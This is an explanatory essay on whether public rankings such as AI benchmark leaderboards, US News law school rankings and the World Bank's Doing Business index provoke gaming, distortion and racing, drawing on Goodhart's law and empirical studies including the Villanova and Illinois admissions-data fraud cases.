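# Do Public AI Leaderboards and National AI Rankings Provoke Racing and Gaming?

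## How a public ranking can change what it ranks

Public rankings order AI models by capability and countries by their readiness for AI. In a ranking, one competitor can rise only if another falls. Company executives quote their models' scores to shareholders, and some governments have set themselves a target rank. Critics suspect that rankings lead developers and governments to pursue higher scores for their own sake, to spend on whatever the scores measure, or to hurry because a rival has moved ahead. Proof of one of these effects is rarely proof of another. Most of the ideas for testing them come from research on older rankings of hospitals, universities and law schools.

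### Rankings, benchmarks, leaderboards and indices

The sociologists Werron and Ringel, in *Rankings*, trace public rankings to 1708, when the French critic Roger de Piles gave painters marks from 0 to 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression. He did not add up the marks, and a table ranked by overall score did not appear until 1810. A typical modern example is "America's Best Hospitals" in *U.S. News and World Report*, which names the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each medical specialty.

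Werron and Ringel define a modern ranking by four elements: a zero-sum comparison, numbers, a visual display such as a table, and publication. The activity being ranked need not be zero-sum. A university can publish more research without any other university publishing less, and two universities may grow by working together. In a ranking, though, a university can move up only if another moves down. On this account, the published table creates a contest for reputation that the underlying activity did not contain.

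Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A leaderboard is a public, regularly updated ranking of models. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, distinguish static leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on fixed tests, from arena leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank them by people's votes on their answers.

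National rankings usually use a composite index, which is a weighted sum of many indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses the Technology Achievement Index as its running example. That index combines eight indicators, including patents, telephones and years of schooling, into one number per country.

### Reactivity

People often change their behavior because they are being measured. Social scientists call this reactivity, and traditionally treated it as a nuisance that spoils a study. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity itself, using the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools. They proposed two mechanisms that produce reactivity.

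One way a public ranking can change what it ranks is through a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which audiences act on a rank and so make it true. Suppose two hospitals give equally good care, but a quirk in the data places one of them 10th and the other 20th. Patients and ambitious young doctors prefer the hospital ranked 10th. With more income and better staff, it becomes the better hospital, which makes the initially mistaken ranking accurate.

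The hospital list's scoring method makes such a loop possible. The magazine described its score as one third reputation among physicians, one third death rates and one third other features. But Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, found that in 2000 reputation alone accounted for over 95% of the variation in final scores, while death rates accounted for less than 1%. If physicians base their opinions partly on last year's list, a high rank sustains itself, though Pope did not test whether they do.

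A ranking can also influence people who distrust it. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, who all distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as a rough aid for narrowing a choice of model. The three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models, whatever they themselves thought of the ranking. The sample is very small, and five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards before, so the study shows that the pattern exists but little about how common it is.

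The other mechanism is commensuration, which means putting unlike things on one scale. Somebody has to choose how much each thing counts, and that choice can decide the ranking. In an invented example, country A scores 80 for research and 40 for workforce skills, while country B scores 55 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. With weights of 40% for research and 60% for skills, B leads by 58 to 56, although neither country has changed. The OECD handbook lists political dispute over the choice of indicators and weights among the drawbacks of composite indices.

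Commensuration also makes small differences look large. A gap of a tenth of a point, well within the noise of most measurements, becomes a whole place in the table, and newspapers report places. In a later conversation, published as *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Sauder suggested that a dean should teach people that a change of one rank means nothing and a change of ten may mean something. Sauder also preferred to call the two mechanisms "concepts" rather than a model. That is fair, because they describe how a ranking could change an organisation but not how much it will.

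### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Strathern's version is the familiar one: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

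In an invented example, a developer spends eight weeks preparing a chatbot for a benchmark of exam questions. The developer's customers care about quality, which here means the percentage of their own questions that the chatbot answers well. The chatbot's benchmark score is that quality plus a gap.

| Weeks of work | Quality | Gap | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 2 | 60 |
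| 4 | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| 6 | 62 | 13 | 75 |
| 8 | 58 | 23 | 81 |

For four weeks the team repairs real weaknesses, and score and quality rise together. Then the easy repairs run out, and the team drills the model on the exam's format. By week six this has raised the score by seven points without benefiting customers. In the last two weeks the drilling begins to worsen the model's answers to ordinary questions, so quality falls while the score rises to its highest point. Anyone who saw only the scores in the right-hand column would think the model had improved steadily.

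El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, express this mathematically as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They call Goodhart's law weak when increasing M further does not help G, as in weeks four to six, and strong when it harms G, as in the last two weeks.

Their proofs concern selection, which can weaken a measure without effort or cunning from anyone. They address whether M still tracks G among the candidates with the highest M in a large pool. The answer depends on how often M and G differ by a very large amount. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the selected candidates fades, but extremely slowly. If the differences follow a power law, very large errors are much more common, and if equally large values of G are rarer than those errors, the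 correlation can turn negative. The top of the list then fills with candidates whose M greatly overstates their G.

For such thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates. A correlation of 0.9, which is high by social science standards, justifies selecting roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. The rule assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and it would be far too pessimistic for a ranking with thin-tailed errors. Still, it explains how a test can reliably separate good models from bad ones but be poor at identifying the best.

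*U.S. News* and the AI leaderboards also rank organisations that can read the rules, which creates a further problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four versions of Goodhart's law, and illustrates the simplest with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In this "regressional" version, height is imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest recruit will usually not be the best. In the "extremal" version, the correlation may break down at extreme heights. In the "causal" version, making players taller might not make them better. In the "adversarial" version, recruits who learn the rule can put lifts in their shoes. Only the adversarial version involves deception, so a score that no longer reflects quality is weak evidence, on its own, that somebody cheated.

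### Gaming, distortion and racing

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the quality the score is meant to measure. It may be fraudulent, as when an organisation submits false data, or legal. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any strategic action to lift a model's leaderboard position, which would include honestly improving a model in order to climb.

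A sign of gaming is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same quality does not. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, builds such a check into its contests. Competitors receive the test questions without the answers. During the contest, the site scores their entries on one part of the test for a public leaderboard, and it keeps the other part back for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015) cites numerous forum posts by Kaggle users about public scores that turned out to be inflated compared with the final ones. Such a gap can arise innocently, because a team that submits many versions and keeps the one that scores best will owe part of its score to luck. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, can also be an accident of collecting text from the web. Establishing that a score was gamed therefore requires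 knowing how the gap arose.

Gaming can do harm beyond making a ranking misleading. New York State has published each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery since 1991. A hospital can lower its rate by operating better or by avoiding the sickest patients. The rates are adjusted for how ill patients are, but no adjustment is perfect. Pope cites research that found that hospitals and surgeons did select their patients, and that New York did significantly worse than comparison states as a result.

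Distortion means moving money or effort towards what a ranking counts and away from more valuable things it does not count. It can happen even when every figure is true. For example, the *U.S. News* hospital score includes the ratio of nurses to beds, so a hospital might hire nurses to raise that ratio and close a useful outpatient clinic to pay for them. To show distortion, a researcher would want evidence that budgets or staffing shift after the publisher announces or changes the formula, and shift more among ranked organisations than among similar unranked ones. The researcher would also have to argue that what lost out was worth more than what gained, because if the nurses were worth more than the clinic, the ranking did some good. This value judgement is the step that people alleging distortion most often skip.

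Racing means working or releasing faster, or with less care, because of a rival's position. Showing that a ranking caused racing requires evidence of a change in timing or care that would not have happened without the ranking. For example, internal messages might show that a company brought a launch forward, or cut short its safety tests, when a competitor took first place. Two launches in the same week are very weak evidence. Showing that a ranking makes organisations compete is not enough either, since universities can compete for standing for decades without hurrying anything. Brankovic, Ringel and Werron (2018), in *How Rankings Produce Competition*, observe that people often assume a connection between rankings and competition and seldom examine it closely. Formal models of races can suggest when rivals would speed up, but only actual cases can show that they did.

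### Why cause is hard to establish

Organisations that appear in rankings would face pressure from customers, investors and rivals even without the rankings. A developer that rushes out a model a week after a competitor tops a leaderboard may be reacting to the ranking, to losing customers to the competitor's better model, or to both. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* notes that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but one would expect that even if no buyer looked at leaderboards, because good models tend both to rank well and to sell well.

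Pope faced the same difficulty with hospitals, and the solution is a useful standard for everything else. The data covered older Americans on Medicare, a public insurance scheme whose prices individual hospitals cannot change. When a hospital rose one place in a specialty, its number of non-emergency patients in that specialty increased by about 1%. But the ranking may not have caused the increase, since the hospital may have improved and patients may have heard about it from friends.

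Three checks count against this. Emergency patients, who have little chance to choose a hospital, did not respond to rank. Next year's rank did not predict this year's patient numbers, though it should have if news of real improvements was spreading before publication. The magazine also prints an underlying quality score beside each rank. When Pope held that score constant, rank still mattered, so hospitals with nearly the same score drew different numbers of patients because they were ranked differently.

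This is strong evidence that a published ranking influences its audience, although Pope could not separate the response of patients from that of the doctors who refer them. The evidence does not show that any hospital changed its conduct. A comparable study of leading AI developers would be harder because there are few of them and they have no obvious counterpart to the emergency patients.

### The case for rankings

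Rankings exist because buyers and voters know too little. Pope estimates that the hospital list led over 15,000 Medicare patients to switch to higher-ranked hospitals in about ten years, and moved more than $750 million with them. How much good this did depends on whether the list was accurate, and it may not have been, because it was based almost entirely on reputation. For countries, the OECD handbook says that composite indices are easier to read than many separate indicators, promote accountability and put a government's performance at the centre of debate.

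Rankings can also expose poor performers. Pope describes work by Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) on the New York surgery reports, which found that hospitals flagged as significantly worse than average lost patients, while those flagged as better gained none. Jha and Epstein (2006) found no shift in market share in their study of the same reports, so the effect is uncertain even there.

A public test may be the quickest way for an unknown entrant to get noticed. Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how an outsider beat much bigger rivals on reasoning benchmarks and shook stock markets around the world. Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts nearly every standard complaint about benchmarks but still argues that competitive leaderboard climbing has been the main way machine learning advances. When a rival's lead prompts a developer to make real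 improvements to its model, reactivity benefits everyone.

There is also evidence that the order of models on a benchmark can be more reliable than their scores. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, was the central benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s and drew heavy competition for nearly a decade. Researchers later built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, and retrained the main models of that period on it from scratch. Hardt reports that the models came out in the same order, although absolute scores generally do not carry over from one dataset to another. Rankings of language models are less stable. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so one model may have had more practice at a test than another. Popular benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding some weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

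## US law schools and the U.S. News ranking

*U.S. News* first ranked American law schools in 1987, when it asked 183 law deans to name the ten best and 96 replied. Since 1990 it has published a ranking every year, using a formula that combines opinion surveys with figures on admissions, jobs and resources. Most deans came to dislike the ranking. Many also changed whom they admitted, whom they gave money to and what their staff worked on, to rise in the ranking or avoid falling.

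### One formula for every school

The magazine often adjusted the details, but the main parts of the formula stayed much the same from the 1990s until 2023. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, give the weights for 2003:

| Component | Share of score | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | Survey of academics (25), survey of practising lawyers (15) |
| Selectivity | 25% | Median LSAT score (12.5), median GPA (10), acceptance rate (2.5) |
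| Jobs and licensing | 20% | Employed nine months after graduation (12), employed at graduation (6), bar exam pass rate (2) |
| Resources | 15% | Main spending per student (9.75), students per teacher (3), other spending per student (1.5), library volumes (0.75) |

The LSAT is the Law School Admission Test, scored from 120 to 180. GPA is an applicant's average undergraduate grade, usually out of 4, and the bar exam is the test graduates must pass to practise law. The magazine added up each school's points and rescaled the totals so that the top school scored 100. For example, if Yale came top with 22 points and the University of Alabama earned 10.4, Alabama's published score would be 47.3.

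Test scores mattered more than the table suggests. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 study by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, which found that a school's median LSAT score alone could account for 90% of the differences in rank. Schools with high scores also tend to have good reputations and job figures, so this does not mean that a school could rise simply by recruiting better test-takers. But the median LSAT was one of the few heavily weighted measures that a dean could change within a year.

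Until 2003, U.S. News numbered only the top 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers, listed alphabetically within each tier. The schools' scores bunched together in the middle, where the numbered list ended and the tiers began, so tiny changes in score moved schools several places or into another tier. Between 1994 and 2003, about 68% of the numbered schools changed rank in a typical year. Sauder and Lancaster consider most of this movement random variation.

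Law schools had no other ranking of similar standing. In most other professional fields, *U.S. News* ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools, but from 1992 it ranked every accredited law school. Business schools could also appear in rankings by *Business Week*, the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Sauder and Espeland (2007), in *Fear of Falling*, interviewed 30 business school administrators to find out whether this made a difference. The administrators, like those at law schools, described moving money and gaming the figures. But business school deans said that having several rankings softened the effect of a small drop, gave schools more control over their reputations and made outsiders more sceptical of any one list. A dean whose school slips in one ranking can advertise its place in another. It is plausible that having several rankings weakened their effect, but 30 interviews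 cannot rule out other differences between law and business schools as the cause.

### What changed inside the schools

The law school research was much larger. Sauder and Espeland conducted 140 open-ended interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with law school administrators, teachers and staff. They visited seven schools to see how the pressure spread within each. They also briefly interviewed 17 admissions staff and about 90 prospective students, read schools' websites and advertising, and followed an online forum for applicants, where they counted 118 discussions about rankings in eight months.

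The interviewees were not neutral. The Law School Admission Council, an association of law schools, paid for the research. It also sent everyone who registered for the LSAT an annual letter criticising the rankings, which 178 of 186 deans signed in 2003. The interviewees had an obvious reason to blame the magazine for their own unpopular decisions, but many of them admitted to things that reflected badly on them, such as spending money in ways they thought wasteful.

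Deans described a steep rise in marketing spending, some of it on glossy brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled in the U.S. News reputation survey. Admissions offices gave more weight to LSAT scores. Careers offices, which had mainly advised students, now concentrated on maximizing the employment rate. Managing the ranking became part of the job in both offices, and older skills, such as judging whether an applicant and a school suited each other, counted for less.

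Alumni, trustees and university presidents also held deans to account for their school's rank. Alumni wrote angry emails when a school fell, and trustees asked why they should give more money to a school in decline. One dean recalled a new university president saying that rankings would be part of the dean's evaluation. Another wanted to ignore the rankings but said, "I work for a president who won't let me." *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions to publication day that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal.

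Few of these deans thought the ranking was accurate. They complied because they believed that applicants, employers and donors trusted it, and a dean who expects others to act on a ranking has to care about it too. The deans could have been wrong about that trust, since people in a profession can alarm one another about a ranking that outsiders barely read.

### What one place was worth

Sauder and Lancaster tested this belief for applicants. They combined the magazine's rankings from 1993 to 2003 with admissions figures for 1996 to 2003 from an official guide to accredited schools, and matched each year's applications to the ranking applicants would have had at the time. They used a statistical model to compare each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything about the school that stayed constant, such as its location, long-standing reputation or a well-known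 tax law programme. They also controlled for school size and national changes in applications.

Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought a school about 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted applicants who enrolled by 0.18 points. Schools in the top tier received about 177 more applications than schools in the fourth, lowest tier, which is close to the gain from rising ten places within the top 50.

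The University of Wisconsin's law school fell from 23rd in the 1996 ranking to 43rd in 1997. Its applications then dropped by about 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, compared with an average drop of 9% for top-tier schools. It lost 170 of its 614 applicants with high LSAT scores.

Comparing a school with itself in earlier years does not rule out the possibility that a budget cut or the loss of well-known professors lowered both its rank and its number of applicants. Unlike Pope's study of hospitals, Sauder and Lancaster's study did not hold an underlying quality score constant. This is less of a concern because much of the movement in rank was noise, and noise in a magazine's formula can hardly put applicants off unless they see the resulting rank.

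Sauder and Lancaster also tested whether the rankings were self-fulfilling, and found that each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants was associated with a gain of about half a place in a later ranking. They call the result a spiral, but their estimates imply a weak one. A school that fell ten places would lose 1.3 percentage points of high-scoring applicants and then fall about another 0.6 of a place. Lost donations or departing teachers might add to the damage, but the study did not measure them.

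The evidence on reputation is mixed. Richard Schmalbeck found in 2001 that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next year's survey. A later study with data bought from the magazine, *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, found that the rankings did affect the academics and lawyers who answer the surveys, as well as applicants, particularly for lower-ranked schools. It calls these "echo effects" and concludes that they tend to keep schools in their current positions.

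The same study found no sign that employers changed the salaries they paid or the share of graduates they hired when a school's rank changed. Yet in a 2004 survey of 221 law firm representatives, 72% said the rankings had affected how they saw law schools. Firms may look at the rankings but still hire from the schools they know. Deans were right that applicants followed the rankings, but they probably overestimated the effect on employers.

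### Scholarships and spending

The shift in scholarships from students who needed money to students with high test scores is the clearest candidate for distortion. The ranking's use of median scores made this shift especially tempting. Suppose a school's median LSAT score is 160. A scholarship that attracts a student with 165 in place of one with 155 helps raise the median, but the same money spent on a poor student with 158, who would otherwise have to turn the school down, does not. Deans told Sauder and Espeland that they were in effect using scholarships to buy the scores they needed.

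Whether this use of aid is a distortion depends on what the money would otherwise have achieved. High scorers benefit from lower fees, and a school may teach better with stronger students. But the schools' offers do not change how many applicants score 165 on the LSAT in a given year, so when one school gains such a student, another loses one, and both have less need-based aid to give. For legal education as a whole, the benefits of this competition seem unlikely to outweigh the loss of places for poorer students.

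Spending per student made up more than 11% of the score in 2003, and the formula ignored what the money achieved. A school could therefore gain points by raising its fees and spending the proceeds, and would lose points if it found a cheaper way to teach equally well. Evidence that schools raised their spending for this reason is weaker than the evidence on scholarships. Sauder and Lancaster found no link between numerical rank and tuition fees in the top 50, although the later study found that rankings may have somewhat influenced fees outside the top 40.

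Nearly all of the evidence on budgets comes from administrators' recollections of why budgets changed, rather than from records of the changes. A comparison with similar unranked schools would be more convincing, but it was impossible because the magazine ranked every accredited law school.

### Gaming within the rules

Other responses improved a school's figures without improving the school. Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several in 2002, and Sauder and Lancaster repeat the list. Schools encouraged applications from people with no real chance of admission, because every rejection made the school look more selective. They kept the first-year class small and later filled the empty seats with good transfer students. They also gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, who then counted as employed.

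A law school could accept transfer students with weak LSAT scores without affecting its published median, because the median covered only the entering class. These students could join in the second year and pay full fees. Until 2009, U.S. News also counted only full-time students' scores, so a school could offer weaker applicants part-time places and move them to the full-time course afterwards.

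The head of admissions at the University of Illinois law school designed a programme around such a gap. It admitted the university's own undergraduates early on the strength of high grades, without asking them to take the LSAT. Above the Law's *Email Scandals* quotes a 2008 email in which this official boasted of catching about 20 students with good grades and "no LSAT score to count against my median". The students may have been good, but it is still gaming to raise a school's median only by admitting students who have no score to report.

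The magazine and the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, closed some of these gaps. *U.S. News* began to count part-time students in 2009, and both bodies tightened the rules on reporting jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work at a law firm. But in an interview about *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which brings together his and Espeland's law school research, Sauder described "a continual game" in which people find ways round each improvement to the measure.

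### False figures at Villanova and Illinois

In February 2011 the law school at Villanova University, near Philadelphia, disclosed that it had inflated the grades and test scores of incoming students in its reports to the American Bar Association (ABA). U.S. News used these figures in its ranking. For 2009, the school reported a median LSAT score of 162 when the true figure was 159, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Villanova Law censured by ABA over admissions-data fraud, but retains accreditation* (2011). HeraldNet reported that staff had inflated LSAT scores by two to three points from 2005 to 2009, and the median GPA by up to 0.16.

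National Jurist's *What to make of the Villanova censure* reports that Villanova fell from 67th to 84th when it submitted correct figures. Its applications dropped by 19%, compared with 11.5% nationally, though bad publicity may explain much of that drop. The fall in rank suggests that a few points on a test could move a school many places in the middle of the ranking, where schools are close together.

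The ABA could have withdrawn Villanova's accreditation. Because the school had reported itself and dealt with the problem thoroughly, the ABA instead censured it publicly in August 2011, made it display the censure on its website for two years, and required audits of its data for at least two years. In November 2012, the Association of American Law Schools also put the school on probation for two years.

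The Illinois case began in late August 2011, when the university's ethics office learned of possible errors in the law school's figures for its new class. The school had advertised a median LSAT score of 168 and a median GPA of 3.81. The ABA Journal's *University of Illinois Releases the Real Stats for Its Incoming Law Class* lists the corrected figures as 163 and 3.7.

In a 114-page report that November, the university's investigators found false LSAT or GPA figures for six of the ten most recent classes and false acceptance rates for four. In three of those four, the school had both overcounted applicants and undercounted offers. According to the ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Admits To Six Years of False LSAT/GPA*, the investigators concluded that the head of admissions, who wrote the 2008 email, had deliberately altered the data and that nobody else had known.

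The ABA was harsher on the school. "The College of Law cheated," it wrote, in a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Is Publicly Censured by the ABA*. Its censure, announced in July 2012, blamed the school for setting aggressive recruiting goals, leaving admissions decisions to one person who stood to gain from meeting those goals, and having no effective checks. The ABA fined Illinois $250,000, its first fine for misreporting consumer data, and ordered the school to employ a compliance monitor for two years. It also ended the early-admissions programme, whose main purpose, it said, was to raise the school's place in the *U.S. News* ranking.

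That finding ties the Illinois programme directly to the ranking. The motive for the false numbers is a little less certain at both schools, since good figures also impress applicants who never open the magazine. An ABA spokesman told reporters in 2012 that Illinois and Villanova were the only schools it had censured for inflating their numbers in 25 years. Both universities revealed the false figures themselves, so other schools may have cheated without anybody noticing. The ABA Journal's *US News Won't Alter Old Surveys* reports that U.S. News left its past rankings unchanged after Villanova's admission. The World Bank, by contrast, abandoned its own business ranking in 2021 after discovering manipulated data.

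### The 2022 boycott and the new formula

On November 16, 2022, Yale Law School, which had come first in every annual ranking, announced that it would stop supplying data to *U.S. News*. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of schools followed over the next few months, including Stanford, Columbia and Berkeley. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the formula pushed schools to give scholarships to high scorers instead of students in need. She also said it gave schools too little credit for graduates who took public-interest fellowships paid for by their school or went on to another degree.

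The schools could refuse to fill in the magazine's questionnaire, but they could not leave the ranking. The ABA requires them to publish most of the relevant figures, and *U.S. News* told deans in January 2023 that it would rank every school from public data. It also changed the formula, and the ranking published that May no longer counted spending per student, which the magazine could not get without the schools' help.

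| Component | 2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Spending per student | 11.25% | 0% |
| Students per teacher, and library | 3.75% | 7% |

The change removed one likely source of distortion and weakened another, since a higher median LSAT score now counted for much less. It also gave full credit for long-term, full-time fellowships that schools paid for themselves, which addressed one of Gerken's complaints but gave rich schools more reason to employ their own graduates. Bar exam results create a similar problem, because a school can raise its pass rate either by teaching better or by dismissing weak students before they sit the exam, much as New York hospitals could turn away the sickest patients.

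Much less is known about what schools did next. If deans were using scholarships to attract high LSAT scorers and raise their schools' rank, those scholarships should have become less generous after 2023 relative to need-based aid. The ABA collects yearly figures on scholarships, so researchers can look for this. They will have trouble isolating the cause, because the number of applicants has changed sharply since then, and the Supreme Court's June 2023 decision ending race-conscious admissions gave schools a separate reason to rethink how they select students. Deans might also keep paying for high scores because applicants and rival schools still treat them as a mark of prestige.

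Criticism of the ranking's quality continued after the boycott. In *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, Sag (2024) called the rankings landscape "dire". Sag objected in particular to the opinion surveys and would replace them with data on how often other scholars cite a school's research.

### What applicants gained

Sag nevertheless thinks abolishing rankings would be a mistake. The United States has more than 190 accredited law schools, and no applicant can investigate them all. *U.S. News* made the same argument in 1990, complaining that buyers could learn more about compact-disc players than about professional schools, and that some educators preferred this.

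A few deans saw benefits in the ranking. One told Espeland and Sauder that a dean could once "pontificate" about how great a programme was, but that with published numbers "it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". Others conceded that the ranking had led schools to publish more and better information about themselves. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin argued in 1998 that even an inaccurate ranking can be useful, because if the best students and the best employers both use it, it helps them find each other. That argument is much weaker if employers do not hire by rank.

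An official guide already offered an alternative, publishing the figures without ranking the schools, but few people seem to have used it. When Sauder and Espeland asked prospective students what they had read or planned to read, 42 named the *U.S. News* rankings and only 6 named the official guide. The ranking reached people whom the unranked figures did not, which is a point in its favour.

The ranking did not give applicants everything they needed. Admissions staff complained that applicants chose a slightly higher-ranked school over one that suited them better. During the boycott, a post on Leiter Reports (2022), a philosophy blog, argued that a school can be good for a future professor and bad for a student who needs a well-paid job, and proposed several rankings for different kinds of student. Separate rankings would keep most of the benefit to applicants and, if the business schools'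 experience is a guide, would also reduce the pressure on deans.

### Whether the schools were racing

Law schools had little reason to hurry. They admit students once a year on a shared calendar, and a school gains no lasting lead by teaching a course or opening a clinic a few months before other schools. Illinois did recruit some students early, but the official's email shows that it wanted them because they had no test scores. The investigators described deliberate falsification over several years. The school also had no effective checks on its data, and such carelessness can be a sign of racing, but nothing in their findings suggests that staff cut corners to save time.

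The schools were competing for a fixed number of places. A school that did nothing could fall because others had raised their medians, so each school's spending gave the others a reason to spend more. People often call this an arms race, which is a fair description of the spending, but it offers little evidence about whether a ranking makes anyone move faster.

The ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* describes the findings of three law professors who studied the history of the law school hierarchy. They found that schools competed for position long before 1990, sometimes in ways that resemble those critics now blame on *U.S. News*, and that there had been little movement between levels of the hierarchy since the 1920s. The magazine made that competition public and gave every school a yearly rank to protect, but it did little to change which schools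 were at the top.

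## The World Bank's Doing Business index

Heads of government had to explain their country's rank in the Ease of Doing Business index, much as American law deans had to explain their school's rank to trustees and alumni. The World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, published the index from 2006 to 2019. It ranked countries to push governments to cut the time and money that companies spend on complying with rules, and many governments did change their rules. The Bank scrapped the index in 2021, after investigators found that its managers had pressed staff to alter the data.

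### From questionnaires to a rank

The index mostly measured rules on paper. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a study by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes the method. Each year the Bank asked lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders what the law required of a standard small or medium-sized company, which it described in detail. The questions about construction permits, for example, concerned one kind of warehouse. The answers applied to each country's largest business city or, from 2015, to the two largest in countries with over 100 million people. This method let the Bank cover 190 countries every year on a modest budget, but it could miss what happened to ordinary firms in other towns.

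By 2019 the Bank was combining 41 indicators into ten topics, such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes. It ranked countries by an overall score in which the ten topics counted equally. Measures of time, cost and paperwork, on which a lower figure was better, made up 62.5% of the weight. Another 26% depended on whether a country had certain laws or institutions, and only 12% on results observed in practice.

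The index weighted its ten topics equally, so a gain of ten points in one topic raised the overall score by one point. As with the law schools, a change that small could move a country several places. In the 2018 edition, a difference of less than one point changed China's rank by seven places.

The Bank put its first data online in 2002 without ranking countries. The 2005 report listed the top 20 countries and the worst performers, and a full ranking followed in 2006. Bank staff had argued in a 2005 paper for a single rank because politicians and journalists would understand it easily. "As in sports," they wrote, "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year, leaders of countries including Algeria, Malawi and Mali had asked the Bank how to improve their ranking instead of asking for general advice on regulation.

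### Targets and reform committees

The fullest study of how governments reacted to the index is *The Power of Ranking*, by the political scientists Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019). They searched English-language news from 2016 and found 51 stories, covering 26 countries, in which senior officials talked about the index. In half of those countries, officials publicly committed to a target rank. President Joko Widodo wanted Indonesia to rise from 109th to 40th. Vladimir Putin had decreed in 2012 that Russia should climb from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018. The search could not show how many governments ignored the index, but it does show that some leaders took the index seriously, as others later did with AI indices.

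By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries averaged 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees helped governments choose reforms for their effect on the ranking.

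The figures fit that explanation, but nobody knows exactly when each committee began work. Governments that were already reforming quickly may have been more likely to set up committees. Committees might also have carried out reforms more thoroughly, so that more reforms earned credit.

### Did reform speed up after 2006?

Doshi and colleagues also compared four official measures of starting a business in 134 countries before and after the full ranking appeared: the number of procedures, the number of days, the cost and the minimum capital an owner had to pay in. They compared each country with itself over time, using a statistical model that controlled for the measure's value in the previous year, income, economic growth, population, type of government and World Bank loans.

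All four measures were lower from 2006 onwards than before, but they had already been falling. When the researchers added a steady yearly trend to the model, the 2006 drops in days and minimum capital disappeared. Costs were still about 5% lower than the trend implied and procedures about 2% lower, but both results were statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard.

The researchers point out that a clean break was unlikely because the Bank had introduced data, lists and ranks one after another. Governments also need time to change laws. But the ranking reached every country at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and any other worldwide change around 2006 could have produced the same pattern. The pattern alone is weak evidence that publishing ranks sped up reform. The officials' statements and the committees make the case more convincing.

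### What a rank did to investors

Governments often said that a better rank would attract investment. Countries with better ranks do receive more foreign investment, but this could be because their rules are better. To separate the effect of the rank from that of the rules, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. About three quarters were portfolio managers, and all had worked in the industry for more than five years.

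The investors read about an unnamed emerging economy with India's figures of 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group saw no rank for the country, another saw that it ranked 30th, and another saw that it ranked 130th. The investors then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Difference in average answer | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
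|---|---|---|
| 30th against 130th | 1.13 points higher | 0.1% |
| No rank given against 130th | 0.98 points higher | 0.2% |
| 30th against no rank given | 0.15 points higher | 68% |

A bad rank put investors off, while a good one did little to attract them. The penalty for a bad rank is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers controlled for details such as the investors' experience and strategy, it shrank to 0.59 points, with a 10% probability of arising by chance. The gap between 30th and 130th remained after the same controls.

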